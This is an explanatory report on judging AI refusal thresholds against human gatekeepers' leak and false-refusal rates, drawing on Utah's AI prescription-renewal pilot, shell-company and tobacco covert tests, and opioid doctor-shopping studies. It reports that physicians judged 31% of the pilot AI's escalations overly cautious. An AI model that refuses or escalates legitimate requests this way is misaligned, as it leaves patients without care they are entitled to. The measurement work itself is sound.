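# Setting AI refusal thresholds against the error rates of human gatekeepers

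## Gatekeepers, leaks and refusal thresholds

A gatekeeper is a person or system that grants or refuses requests for something that can do harm in the wrong hands. Prescribing doctors, loan officers, content moderators and suppliers of hazardous materials are gatekeepers who all sometimes grant requests that they should refuse under their own rules. AI systems have begun to take over some of these decisions. Before one does, a regulator or company has to decide how many bad requests the system may grant. A limit of zero is rarely workable, because a gatekeeper that never grants a bad request usually turns away many people with good reasons for asking.

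In prescribing, a patient asks for a medicine and a clinician decides whether it is safe and warranted. Since January 2026, an AI service named Doctronic has handled some of these requests in Utah. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a patient picks from a list of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4 for a renewal. In lending, an applicant asks for money and an underwriter, either a person or a program, judges whether the applicant is honest and able to repay. A bad request might come from a borrower who has invented an income, or from one whose debts exceed what the lender's criteria allow.

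In content moderation, a user in effect asks a platform to carry a post, and the platform leaves it up or takes it down. People and software already share this work on a very large scale. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records of moderation actions that eight platforms filed in the European Union in the second half of 2025. Dual-use information and materials, such as a protocol for growing a pathogen or a length of synthetic DNA, are used in legitimate research but could also be used in an attack. A supplier, or a chatbot that answers technical questions, has to judge which purpose a request serves.

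### Leaks and false refusals

A leak is a request that a gatekeeper granted but should have refused under its own rules. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the gatekeeper refused. Neither term depends on the outcome. An approved loan application with a false income is a leak even if the borrower repays in full. A patient may also be harmed without a leak, by reacting badly to a medicine that every guideline supported.

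Suppose that a gatekeeper receives 1,000 requests and that 50 of them are bad.

| | Refused | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 40 | 10 (leaks) | 50 |
| Legitimate requests | 95 (false refusals) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The gatekeeper grants 10 of the 50 requests that should be refused, so the leak rate is 20%. The gatekeeper also refuses 95 of the 950 legitimate requests, so the false refusal rate is 10%. Engineers call this kind of table a confusion matrix, a leak a false negative, and a false refusal a false positive. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* sets out the same four cells for a spam filter.

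Technical reports also often use the terms recall and precision. Recall is the share of bad requests that the gatekeeper refuses, here 80%, so the leak rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of refused requests that deserved refusal, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Precision is low despite the high recall because legitimate requests outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false refusal rate produces more wrong refusals than right ones.

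A performance figure can mislead readers who don't know its denominator. The same ten leaks are 1.2% of the 865 granted requests but 20% of the bad requests. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is 89.5% in the table, but a gatekeeper that granted everything would score 95% while letting every bad request through. Google advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

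Published moderation figures show that a reader who sees only a high accuracy score could miss a high leak rate. European Union rules require large platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated moderation, and Trujillo and colleagues tabulated the results for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015. Taken at face value, those recalls mean leak rates of 48% and 99.85%. The YouTube figure is hard to believe, particularly as the company reported near-perfect recall for advertisements, and the platforms may not all count missed posts in the same way.

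Both error rates are measured per request, not per person, and someone who wants something they should not get may ask more than once.

### What moving the threshold does

A gatekeeper seldom knows for certain that a request is bad, so it relies on an estimate of risk. In software this is usually a score, and in a doctor's office it is an unwritten judgement. The refusal threshold is the estimated risk above which the gatekeeper refuses.

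Suppose software scores the apparent risk of each of the 1,000 requests from 0 to 100, and the table above shows the result of refusing everything over 60. If the operator lowers the threshold to 50, the gatekeeper also refuses the 126 requests that scored between 50 and 60, of which 6 are bad and 120 are legitimate. Leaks fall from 10 to 4, a rate of 8%, while false refusals rise from 95 to 215, a rate of about 23%.

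If the operator instead raises the threshold to 75, the gatekeeper also grants the 12 bad requests and 60 legitimate ones that score between 60 and 75. Leaks rise to 22, or 44% of bad requests, while false refusals drop to 35, or just under 4% of legitimate ones. No change to the threshold can improve both rates. The gatekeeper cannot use the score to tell bad requests from legitimate ones within the affected band, so both kinds switch between refused and granted together. Refusing every request would prevent all leaks but cause 950 false refusals, and all 50 bad requests would leak if the gatekeeper avoided false refusals by granting everything.

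Lowering the threshold also means refusing more legitimate requests for each leak stopped. Going from 75 down to 60, the gatekeeper turns away 5 legitimate requests for each leak it stops. Going from 60 down to 50, it turns away 20. If the score ranks requests reasonably well, the last few leaks tend to be the hardest to stop without refusing legitimate requests, because the bad requests that remain are the ones that most resemble legitimate ones. These ratios don't determine where to stop. Google warns against defaulting to the middle of the scale when one error is worse than the other or when bad cases are rare, and both conditions usually hold in gatekeeping.

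Only a more discerning gatekeeper, one whose scores better separate bad requests from legitimate ones, can reduce both errors. A second gatekeeper that checked applicants' records as well as their forms might end up with 5 leaks and 38 false refusals on the same 1,000 requests, for rates of 10% and 4%. The first gatekeeper could not match those rates at any threshold. The usual measure of discernment is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a number between 0 and 1 for a model's ability to separate two classes. AUC does not depend on any one threshold, so a high value does not guarantee a low leak rate, because an operator with a very discerning system can use the whole advantage to grant more requests.

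Discernment depends heavily on the information the gatekeeper has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees the Doctronic pilot and can relax state rules for companies testing new technology. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a pharmacy dispensing record, which lists the medicines a patient has collected, with a full electronic health record, which may also include recent laboratory results, vital signs and notes from other doctors. A dispensing record does not show kidney function, which matters for patients taking metformin, a common diabetes drug. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, made the same point about the pilot: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A stricter threshold would not help a patient with failing kidneys if the score does not account for kidney function.

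### Escalation

Many gatekeepers can escalate a request, which means passing it to a human, as well as grant or refuse it. A system can use two thresholds, granting requests below the lower one, refusing those above the upper one and escalating those in between, or it can follow fixed rules. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic ask each patient requesting the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and send the request to a physician if the patient answers yes to any question.

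In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information in the remaining 9%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

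Counting a request as bad if the reviewing physician thought it needed more information before renewal allows a rough conversion of these percentages into error rates. Per 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 65 bad ones and escalated about 193 other bad ones, a leak rate of roughly 25% alongside the reported 91% agreement. It also escalated about 87 of the 742 requests that physicians would have renewed, or 12%.

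The leak rate depends on who decides what counts as a bad request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the recommendations the first had not approved, and that at least one of them approved 97% of all recommendations. If a recommendation counts as a leak only when both physicians withheld approval, and the escalated cases are left unchanged, the leak rate falls to about 10%. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so both figures are more useful for illustrating the calculation than as evidence about the system. During this phase a physician also had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the leaks were errors in the AI's recommendations, and patients did not receive medicines on its decision alone.

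An unnecessary escalation delays the patient and takes up a clinician's time, but it does less harm than a false refusal. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) excerpts the state's data sheet, which records that patients whose requests the AI escalated got a telehealth appointment with a human. Leaks can still happen after escalation, because the human reviewer has a leak rate too and may be working through a long queue.

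Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to its overly cautious escalations. But in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic only moves the threshold, the system will approve some of the 193 requests it was right to escalate, along with some of the 87 it escalated unnecessarily. If the company gives the system better information or better rules, it may be able to approve the 87 and still escalate most of the 193.

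Later figures from the pilot are harder to convert into a leak rate. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and that 13 of the reviewed renewals had safety concerns where both physicians disagreed with the AI. Those 13 are probable leaks, but an evaluator would also need the number of bad requests that the AI stopped.

### Three candidate standards

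Suppose the table of 1,000 requests describes the people who currently make the decision. Their measured leak rate of 20% and false refusal rate of 10% are the human baseline for any AI system that replaces them. There are three broad views on how often that system should be allowed to leak.

A parity standard allows the AI to leak no more often than the human baseline, which here means at most 10 of every 50 bad requests. A stricter standard requires the AI to leak less often than the baseline. If the limit were half the human rate, the AI could leak 5 of every 50. An absolute limit sets a maximum leak rate, or a maximum amount of harm, without reference to human performance. It might allow one leak in every 50 bad requests, or none for some class of request, and can be tighter or looser than parity depending on how careful the people were. A gatekeeper can meet any of these standards by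 refusing everyone, so whoever sets the standard must also limit false refusals.

Versions of all three have come up in Utah, though the arguments there have been about safeguards, records and drugs rather than leak rates. State officials told the medical licensing board, in the *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that the pilot's safety measures were "designed to replicate the standard of care", which is close to parity. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports a similar view from Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts, who want AI prescribing to meet rigorous standards akin to those for human doctors. A proposal to require full health records for every renewal would have held the AI to a stricter standard than people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended against it, partly because several conventional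 ways of renewing a prescription do not meet that requirement either. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page states that the AI will not handle controlled substances, which amounts to an absolute limit of zero for those drugs, however often doctors wrongly prescribe them.

Two of the three standards start from a human error rate, and even someone who prefers an absolute limit will usually want to know whether the change makes matters better or worse. Human performance is a natural reference point because it describes the risk people already live with, in the same units as the AI's errors. Often nobody knows the human error rate. A person who is wrongly refused may complain, but someone who is wrongly approved has every reason to keep quiet, and the gatekeeper who approved the request believed at the time that it was legitimate. Any harm may appear months later and somewhere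 else, or never. Finding the rate therefore takes a deliberate second look, such as covert tests in which investigators pose as ordinary applicants, or audits of past decisions. For prescription renewals, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described covering clinicians who approve requests from a queue with limited individual review, but it acknowledged that precise national data on how closely clinicians look at each renewal are limited. It based its comparison with human practice on the information people have when they decide, and had no measured figure for how often they decide wrongly.

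## How to measure how often human gatekeepers leak

To measure a human leak rate, investigators need to know how many bad requests reached the gatekeepers and how many of those the gatekeepers granted. The gatekeepers' own files rarely contain either number. Investigators can instead submit their own bad requests, link records that no single gatekeeper saw together, have someone else decide old cases again, or wait to see which grants end badly. These methods can give very different rates for the same gatekeepers.

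### Covert tests

In a covert test, investigators write the requests themselves, so they know each one is bad. The share that gatekeepers grant directly measures the leak rate for that kind of request.

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports one of the largest covert tests, which checked whether firms that set up shell companies ask their customers for proof of identity. A shell company has no real business of its own. Most have lawful uses, such as holding assets, but a criminal can hide behind one if nobody recorded who owns it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure that authorities can identify the real owners. In practice, this depends on the firms asking for proof of identity.

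The researchers used web searches to list 3,773 firms, 1,785 of them in the United States. They emailed the firms as 21 invented consultants, asking what identity documents the firm would need. Each consultant wanted to limit his tax and liability and keep his affairs confidential. The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In other versions, he worked on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, advised Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. If a firm did not reply within about a week, the researchers wrote again. Two coders classified each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

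*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives combined results for 7,146 approaches. The original report gives a total of 7,466, with similar rates.

| Response | Approaches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% |
| Refused to do business | 747 | 10% |
| Asked for identity documents | 1,418 | 20% |
| Offered a company with no identification | 616 | 9% |

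The leak rate is 9% if silence counts as a refusal, and 22% if only the 2,781 replies count. The researchers later sent the silent firms a harmless enquiry asking little more than whether they were still in business. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that fewer than 5% of the silent firms in the part of the experiment it covers answered, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with caution. Whether silence is counted as refusal matters most for American firms, which offered an untraceable company in 9% of approaches but 42% of replies. The rate among replies is the closer comparison for someone setting a standard for an AI system that will answer every request.

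The rate also depended on who was asking. Firms offered an untraceable company to 8.7% of the control consultants, 8.9% of those with the corruption profile and 5.4% of those with the terrorism profile. A single leak rate for "bad requests" can therefore hide large differences between types of request. When the same team later approached banks for corporate accounts, the banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024, *Banking bad?*).

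Some of the 616 offers may not strictly be leaks, because the researchers judged every firm against the international standard. The United States did not regulate these firms at the time, so an American firm that asked for no documents may have broken no US rule. Allred and colleagues describe a follow-up survey in which roughly 70% of firms did not know about the standard.

The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so a firm that offered a company by email might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. This probably made little difference, since one of them had taken 45 firms through to the final step in an earlier study and none changed its requirements. The choice of firms may matter more. Web searches find firms with a public presence, which authorities are more likely to watch, so Allred and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem. When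 the team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with a different pool of firms, about 10% of approaches led to an offer with no identification required.

### How test applicants differ from real seekers

American states have tested tobacco shops since the 1990s by sending in underage buyers under the federal Synar programme. *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*, from the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health (SAMHSA), puts the national rate of illegal sales at 40.1% in 1997, 8.5% in 2011 and 9.6% in 2018. These rates apply to the standard test buyer, a non-smoker who does not know the shop, dresses plainly, tells the truth about their age and often shows no ID.

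Real underage smokers are better at buying tobacco than the test buyers in standard compliance checks. DiFranza and colleagues, in *Is the standard compliance check protocol a valid measure* (2001), sent two groups of buyers to the same 160 shops in Massachusetts. One group followed the standard script, while the other was made up of young smokers who dressed and behaved normally and could lie about their age. The smokers' odds of a sale were 5.7 times as high, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 22. An odds ratio overstates the change in the sales rate. If shops sold to 10% of standard buyers, for example, this ratio would mean they sold to about 39% of smokers.

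Lee, Gregory and colleagues (2016), in *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, reviewed ten experiments of this kind. In one, teenagers bought snacks from the same clerk on four earlier visits, and their odds of getting cigarettes were 5.5 times those of strangers. In another, clerks who asked for ID sold to 12.2% of the teenagers who handed over a real card showing they were too young, and to 1.9% of those who said they had no ID. But a forged note from the buyer's father sharply reduced sales, and clerks mostly laughed at it.

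Results also depend on the individual tester. In a Massachusetts experiment with three teenage boys, one succeeded in 26.5% of attempts and another in 88.4%, and their overall success rate rose with practice. A test that uses only a few testers partly measures how convincing they are.

Changing the testers can make it look as if the gatekeepers have changed. The California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025) shows that the share of shops selling illegally rose from 5.4% in 2018 to 17.9% in 2019. In 2019, the state also replaced its 15- and 16-year-old buyers with buyers aged 18 to 20, who are harder to tell from legal customers, so the shops may not have become any more careless.

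These biases mostly make covert tests understate leaks to real seekers. A test can also overstate them if its applicants are more skilled than most seekers, or if investigators pick gatekeepers they already suspect. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Could Take Stronger Enforcement Action Against Tobacco Retailers* (2023) reports more than a million federal inspections between 2010 and 2019, 10% of which found violations. Inspectors had instructions to consider areas with high youth tobacco use, and they returned within a year after 88% of the inspections that found violations. The 10% is therefore not the rate for a typical shop, nor is it purely a rate of underage sales, because only 63% of the inspections were undercover purchases. Oregon avoided the selection problem in 2025 by testing more than 99% of its licensed shops, and 11% sold to the underage buyer, according to the Oregon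 Health Authority's *Oregon sees big gains in youth protection through tobacco retail compliance* (2026).

### Linked records

Some bad requests look legitimate to gatekeepers who each see only one. A patient who gets the same opioid from ten doctors may give each of them a plausible story, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the ten prescriptions. By linking records, investigators can study people who actually make such requests, on a larger scale than any covert test could.

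*Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”* (McDonald and Carlson, 2013) uses 146.1 million opioid prescriptions from 2008, covering about three-quarters of American retail pharmacies. A data company had matched prescriptions to patients using encrypted names, birth dates, addresses and insurance details. The records contained no diagnoses, so the researchers could not tell whether a patient with many prescribers was misusing drugs or had a painful illness and badly coordinated care.

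The simplest approach is to pick a cut-off, such as more than five prescribers in a year, and count every patient above it. McDonald and Carlson found that any fixed cut-off would misclassify many patients. They instead fitted a model that treated patients as a mixture of three groups, each finding new prescribers at a different rate, and estimated the size of the most extreme group. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.3% to 12.8% of opioid patients, depending on the place and the definition.

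Linked records miss seekers who use false names and those who deceive only one gatekeeper. Failed matches also hide leaks, while loose definitions and false matches lead to legitimate patients being counted as suspicious. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and readers need to know the rule the investigators used. Dispensing records also leave out refusals, so they can show what share of prescriptions went to suspicious patients but not how often doctors refused such patients. And a doctor who had no access to the other nine prescriptions may have followed every rule, in which case the leak is a failure of the whole system rather than of that doctor.

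### Blind second review

In a blind second review, experienced people decide a sample of old cases again without knowing what the first gatekeeper decided or how the cases turned out. A reviewer who sees the original approval may look for reasons to agree with it, and one who knows a borrower defaulted may find warning signs nobody could have been expected to notice. The sample should include refusals as well as grants, so that the review shows both how many bad requests leaked through and how many the gatekeeper stopped.

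A second review is good at catching careless errors, such as a clinician overlooking a drug interaction that is plainly in the notes. It is much less effective at catching deception, because the reviewer usually sees the same file as the first gatekeeper, and a forged payslip that fooled one underwriter may well fool another. Reviewers therefore tend to undercount leaks caused by deception.

When leaks are rare, reviewers' mistakes can instead make the count too high. The gatekeeper from the earlier table granted 865 requests, of which 10 were leaks. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of leaks and wrongly objects to 3% of legitimate grants. That reviewer will flag 8 leaks and about 26 legitimate grants, so the gatekeeper will appear to leak more than three times as often as they do. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks only the 34 flagged cases, and makes mistakes independently,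 about 7 will remain. That count is too low, because the second reviewer never sees the leaks that the first one missed.

The second physician's check in the Utah prescribing pilot was one-sided in the same way, because it could remove supposed leaks from the count but not add any. The shell-company researchers had two people classify every reply, so they could catch mistakes in either direction. Investigators can also mix in a few invented cases with known answers to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

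### Later outcomes and selective labels

Loan defaults, overdoses and missed court dates are often the easiest evidence to get, because somebody already records them. But they measure leaks imperfectly, because they include legitimate approvals that ended badly and miss leaks that caused no visible harm.

Investigators can also observe outcomes only for requests that somebody granted. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. An investigator measuring a leak rate may likewise be able to count the bad requests that got through but not the ones that the gatekeeper stopped. The investigator can't safely assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar paperwork, because the gatekeeper may have had a good reason for refusing them that isn't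 in the file.

In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors used differences between judges to get around part of this problem. If cases are assigned to judges largely at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more of them. The extra releases show how defendants behave when a stricter judge would have jailed them. The researchers concluded that judges released many high-risk defendants while jailing many low-risk ones.

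The same reasoning can put limits on a leak rate. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications at random from the same pool. The strict officer grants 700, and 14 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The lenient officer grants 900, and 54 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Judging by the strict officer's records alone, that officer's leak rate could be anywhere from about 4%, if all 300 refused applications were fraudulent, to 100%, if none were.

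The lenient officer's results narrow this range. Because the two piles should be alike, the strict officer's pile probably also held at least 54 fraudulent applications, so the leak rate was at most 14 in 54, or about 26%. We don't know how many of the 100 applications that the lenient officer refused were fraudulent. If all of them were, each pile held 154 fraudulent applications, and the strict officer's leak rate was about 9%. The true rate lies between 9% and 26%, though chance could shift these bounds because the counts are small.

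If there are many officers, an analyst can plot the fraud each one let through against the share of applications they granted, then extend the trend to an imaginary officer who grants everything. Any estimate beyond the most lenient real officer is an extrapolation. The method fails if managers send difficult cases to particular people, because the officers are then no longer handling comparable applications. An organisation could also grant a small random sample of the requests it would normally refuse and see what happens. A lender might accept the losses on small loans, but a supplier of dangerous pathogens could not take that risk.

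### Choosing the denominator

The 10 leaks in the earlier example gave two different rates, and counting seekers or quantities gives two more. Suppose the 50 bad requests came from 20 seekers, the 10 leaks went to 8 of them, and each leak involved three times the quantity of a legitimate grant.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad requests granted (the leak rate) | 10 of 50 | 20% |
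| Share of grants that were bad | 10 of 865 | 1.2% |
| Share of seekers eventually served | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Share of total quantity leaked | 30 of 885 units | 3.4% |

All four figures are correct, but the 1.2% makes the gatekeeper look most careful. The leak rate is the right basis for comparing an AI system with the people it would replace, because it doesn't depend on how many legitimate requests arrive. The share of seekers eventually served is more relevant when one success is enough to do serious harm. Quantity matters most when the harm grows with the amount, as it does with drugs that people resell. In McDonald and Carlson's study, presumed doctor shoppers were 0.7% of opioid purchasers but obtained 1.9% of the prescriptions and 4% of the drugs by weight.

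Each method also tends to produce a different kind of rate. A covert test gives the share of bad requests that are granted, but it can't show how many real grants are bad unless the investigator also knows how often people make such requests. Dispensing records give the share of grants, or of the quantity dispensed, that was bad. Findley and colleagues expressed their results as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one untraceable company. It was about 11 in the first round.

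The measured share of gatekeepers who leak also depends on how many times each one is tested. Lee and colleagues describe a Colorado study in which 16% to 17% of tobacco shops sold to a minor on any one visit, but 25.3% sold at least once across two visits. Comparing one area's single-visit rate with another's two-visit rate would show a difference even if the shops in both areas behaved the same way.

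### Uncertainty in a low rate

If gatekeepers pass 300 covert tests without a leak, their true leak rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, they would have a 99% chance of passing each test and about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300. A higher leak rate would make passing them all even less likely, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When no test produces a leak, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate limit, so an investigator would need about 3,000 tests without a leak to bring it down to 0.1%.

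A leak rate estimated from only a few leaks is also imprecise. Isla Public Media's *Guam retailers have 97.1% compliance with tobacco sales laws* (2026) reports eight violations among 277 shops, a rate of 2.9% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 5.6%. West Virginia's behavioural health bureau (BBH) recorded 145 sales in 1,911 undercover visits in the year to June 2025. Its rate of 7.6% has a narrower interval, from about 6.5% to 8.9%.

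Subgroup results need particular care because the samples can be small. California's 2025 survey tested 964 shops and reported the highest violation rate on the North Coast, at 22.2%, and the lowest on the Central Coast, at 4.5%. Those rates come from four sales in 18 shops and one sale in 22. Their confidence intervals run from about 6% to 48% and from close to zero to 23%, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

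These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Three hundred tests at ten branches of one company, or by three testers, provide less information than 300 unrelated ones. Confidence intervals also account only for random error. If test buyers never show ID, sending more of them would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the rate for real seekers.

### Checklist for a published leak rate

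Anyone planning to use a published figure as a human baseline should be able to answer these questions from the source or its methods:

- What counted as a bad request, and did the investigators apply the gatekeepers' own rules or some other standard?
- How did the investigators choose the gatekeepers? Complaints and past violations usually push the rate up.
- What is the denominator? If the data leave out refused requests, the figure is not a leak rate.
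- How did the investigators count silence, referrals and requests for more information?
- In a covert test, did the applicants behave like real seekers, and how many different applicants were there?
- In a study of linked records, what pattern counted as suspicious, and how much does the rate change under a different rule?
- In a second review, did the reviewers know the original decision, and did anyone check the cases they approved?
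- In a study of outcomes, what did the analysts assume about the people whom the gatekeepers refused?
- How many leaks lie behind the percentage? With fewer than about ten, use the confidence interval and not the single figure.
- If the source reports a trend, did the method or the testers change along the way?
- How many legitimate requests did the same gatekeepers refuse?

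## Prescriptions: pill mills, doctor shopping and AI renewals

People who misuse or resell opioid painkillers get them in two main ways. In a pill mill, a doctor or clinic prescribes opioids to almost anyone who pays, with little or no examination. In doctor shopping, a patient gets prescriptions from many doctors without telling them about each other. Pill-mill doctors usually know the drugs will be misused or resold, but most of the doctors a shopper visits are honest and see a patient with a plausible complaint.

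A human baseline that combines ordinary doctors with pill mills can mislead. Suppose 990 ordinary doctors each receive 2 bad opioid requests a year and grant 10% of them, while 10 pill-mill doctors each receive 1,000 and grant 98%. Together they grant 9,998 of 11,980 bad requests, a leak rate of 83%. But the average of the 1,000 doctors' individual leak rates is only about 11%. An AI system that only had to match the 83% rate could pass while granting most bad requests, at many times the rate of an ordinary doctor.

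### How many patients shop for doctors

McDonald and Carlson tracked everyone who bought an opioid in the first 60 days of 2008 and counted how many different prescribers each person used over the next ten months. After weighting, their sample represented 19 million patients. If all those patients found new prescribers at the same rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen in a fixed period. A model built on that assumption predicted that about 19,000 patients would have more than five prescribers, but 359,000 did.

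A mixture of three groups fitted the counts closely, and adding more groups did not improve the fit. The model assigns a patient this probability of having N prescribers:

P(N) = π₁ × Poisson(N; λ₁) + π₂ × Poisson(N; λ₂) + π₃ × Poisson(N; λ₃)

Here π is the share of patients in a group, λ is the group's average number of prescribers, and Poisson(N; λ) equals λᴺe^(−λ)/N!. The researchers let these values vary with age, sex and whether the patient ever paid cash. The averages for people aged 15 and over were:

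| Group | Share of insured patients | Average prescribers, insured | Share of cash patients | Average prescribers, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.7 | 81.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 15.0% | 2.8 | 17.0% | 3.9 |
| 3 (extreme) | 0.6% | 7.6 | 1.1% | 14.9 |

The model gives each patient a probability of belonging to the extreme group, and the sum of those probabilities is the estimated size of the group. It never labels an individual as a doctor shopper. For example, the weighted data contained 437 insured women born in 1972 who had seen exactly seven prescribers. The model gave each a 47% chance of belonging to the extreme group, so together they added 205 to the estimate.

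Those probabilities show why a fixed cut-off works badly. With the table's average values for insured patients, the formula gives someone with five prescribers about a 5% chance of belonging to the extreme group, rising to about 28% with seven prescribers and 89% with ten. A rule that flagged everyone with more than five would have caught 359,000 people, but the model put only 135,000 patients in the extreme group, so at least 62% of those flagged would have come from the other two groups. The rule would also have missed nearly a quarter of the insured patients in the extreme group, who happened to see five prescribers or fewer.

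These 135,000 patients, the 0.7% of buyers mentioned earlier, averaged 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers, and some saw more than 200 prescribers. Together they bought 4.3 million prescriptions, or 1.9% of the national total. They received 4% of the drugs by weight, enough to give each of them, on average, the equivalent of 109 milligrams of morphine every day of the year.

McDonald and Carlson presumed that these patients were doctor shoppers, but warned that very few could be identified with certainty as diverting drugs to non-medical use. The records lacked diagnoses, but even those might not have settled the matter, because some shoppers fake their symptoms or even their scan reports. They also described their figures as approximate upper bounds. A patient can have a second prescriber for an innocent reason, such as when a family doctor prescribes a few days' supply and refers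 the patient to a specialist. Many such referrals would widen the spread of prescriber counts and make the extreme group look larger than it is.

Studies that define doctor shopping by a fixed cutoff find very different rates depending on the cutoff. McDonald and Carlson describe an analysis of Massachusetts records from 2006 in which 1.6% of patients used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies, and 0.2% used at least five of each.

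The national figures suggest that an ordinary doctor would seldom meet a shopper. About 908,000 people prescribed the opioids in the sample. If the presumed shoppers had been spread evenly among them, each prescriber would have seen one or two shoppers in the year and written them about five prescriptions in total. A doctor could easily miss so few cases, and an audit of that doctor's own records would probably not find them.

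### Prescription monitoring programmes

Doctors who cannot see a patient's other prescriptions have to rely on what the patient tells them. American states have tried to solve this with prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Nearly every state had one by 2012, but McDonald and Carlson report that most physicians did not look patients up before prescribing opioids.

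Doctor shopping did decline in those years. Ronald Simeone's 2017 study estimated that it accounted for 1.75% of US opioid prescriptions in 2008 and 1.27% in 2012. Simeone used a different method from McDonald and Carlson, based on how unlikely each combination of doctors and pharmacies was, but got almost the same figure for 2008, about 4.3 million prescriptions. The databases didn't necessarily cause the national decline, because police, insurers and pharmacies were also becoming stricter.

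Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey tested the databases more directly in a 2018 study of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, by comparing states before and after they adopted monitoring programmes. The programmes had no measurable effect on signs of misuse where doctors could choose whether to check the database. Where the law required them to check, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. The effects were stronger in states that required a check in most circumstances than in those that required one only when the doctor was suspicious. This would make sense if successful doctor shoppers don't arouse suspicion.

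A 2012 New York law required checks from August 2013, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has reported that the number of patients who saw multiple prescribers for the same drugs fell 75% in 2013. That figure comes from comparing one state before and after the change, so it is weaker evidence than the Medicare study. Patients who used several doctors for innocent reasons may also account for part of the fall.

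A database makes doctors better at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones without requiring them to move the refusal threshold. It also makes older human baselines outdated. Most doctors in 2008 were deciding without this information, so an AI system that can search the records could easily beat a leak rate from that year. It would be fairer to compare the system with doctors who have the same database and are required to check it.

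### Florida's pill mills

Hal Johnson and co-authors at the CDC reported in 2014 that 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices in 2010 were in Florida. Drug overdose deaths in the state had risen from 1,804 in 2003 to 2,905 in 2009. McDonald and Carlson's data cover retail pharmacies, so they leave out pills that doctors dispensed themselves.

Prescriptions that went through pharmacies were concentrated too. In a 2016 paper, Hsien-Yen Chang and co-authors studied 38,465 Florida prescribers and classed 1,526 (4%) as high-risk because they stayed among the heaviest opioid prescribers for a full year. They wrote 40% of the state's opioid prescriptions and accounted for 67% of the volume. A state could therefore affect much of the supply by acting against a small number of people. The 67% doesn't measure leaks, though, because the high-risk group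 may well have included pain specialists with very sick patients.

Florida required pain clinics to register from January 2010. Police and federal agents raided clinics in early 2011, and that July the state barred doctors from dispensing the most tightly controlled drugs from their offices, with some exceptions. The state's monitoring programme began collecting records in September. About 250 pain clinics had closed by 2013. Florida doctors made up 98 of the country's 100 largest office dispensers of oxycodone in 2010, 13 in 2012 and none in 2013.

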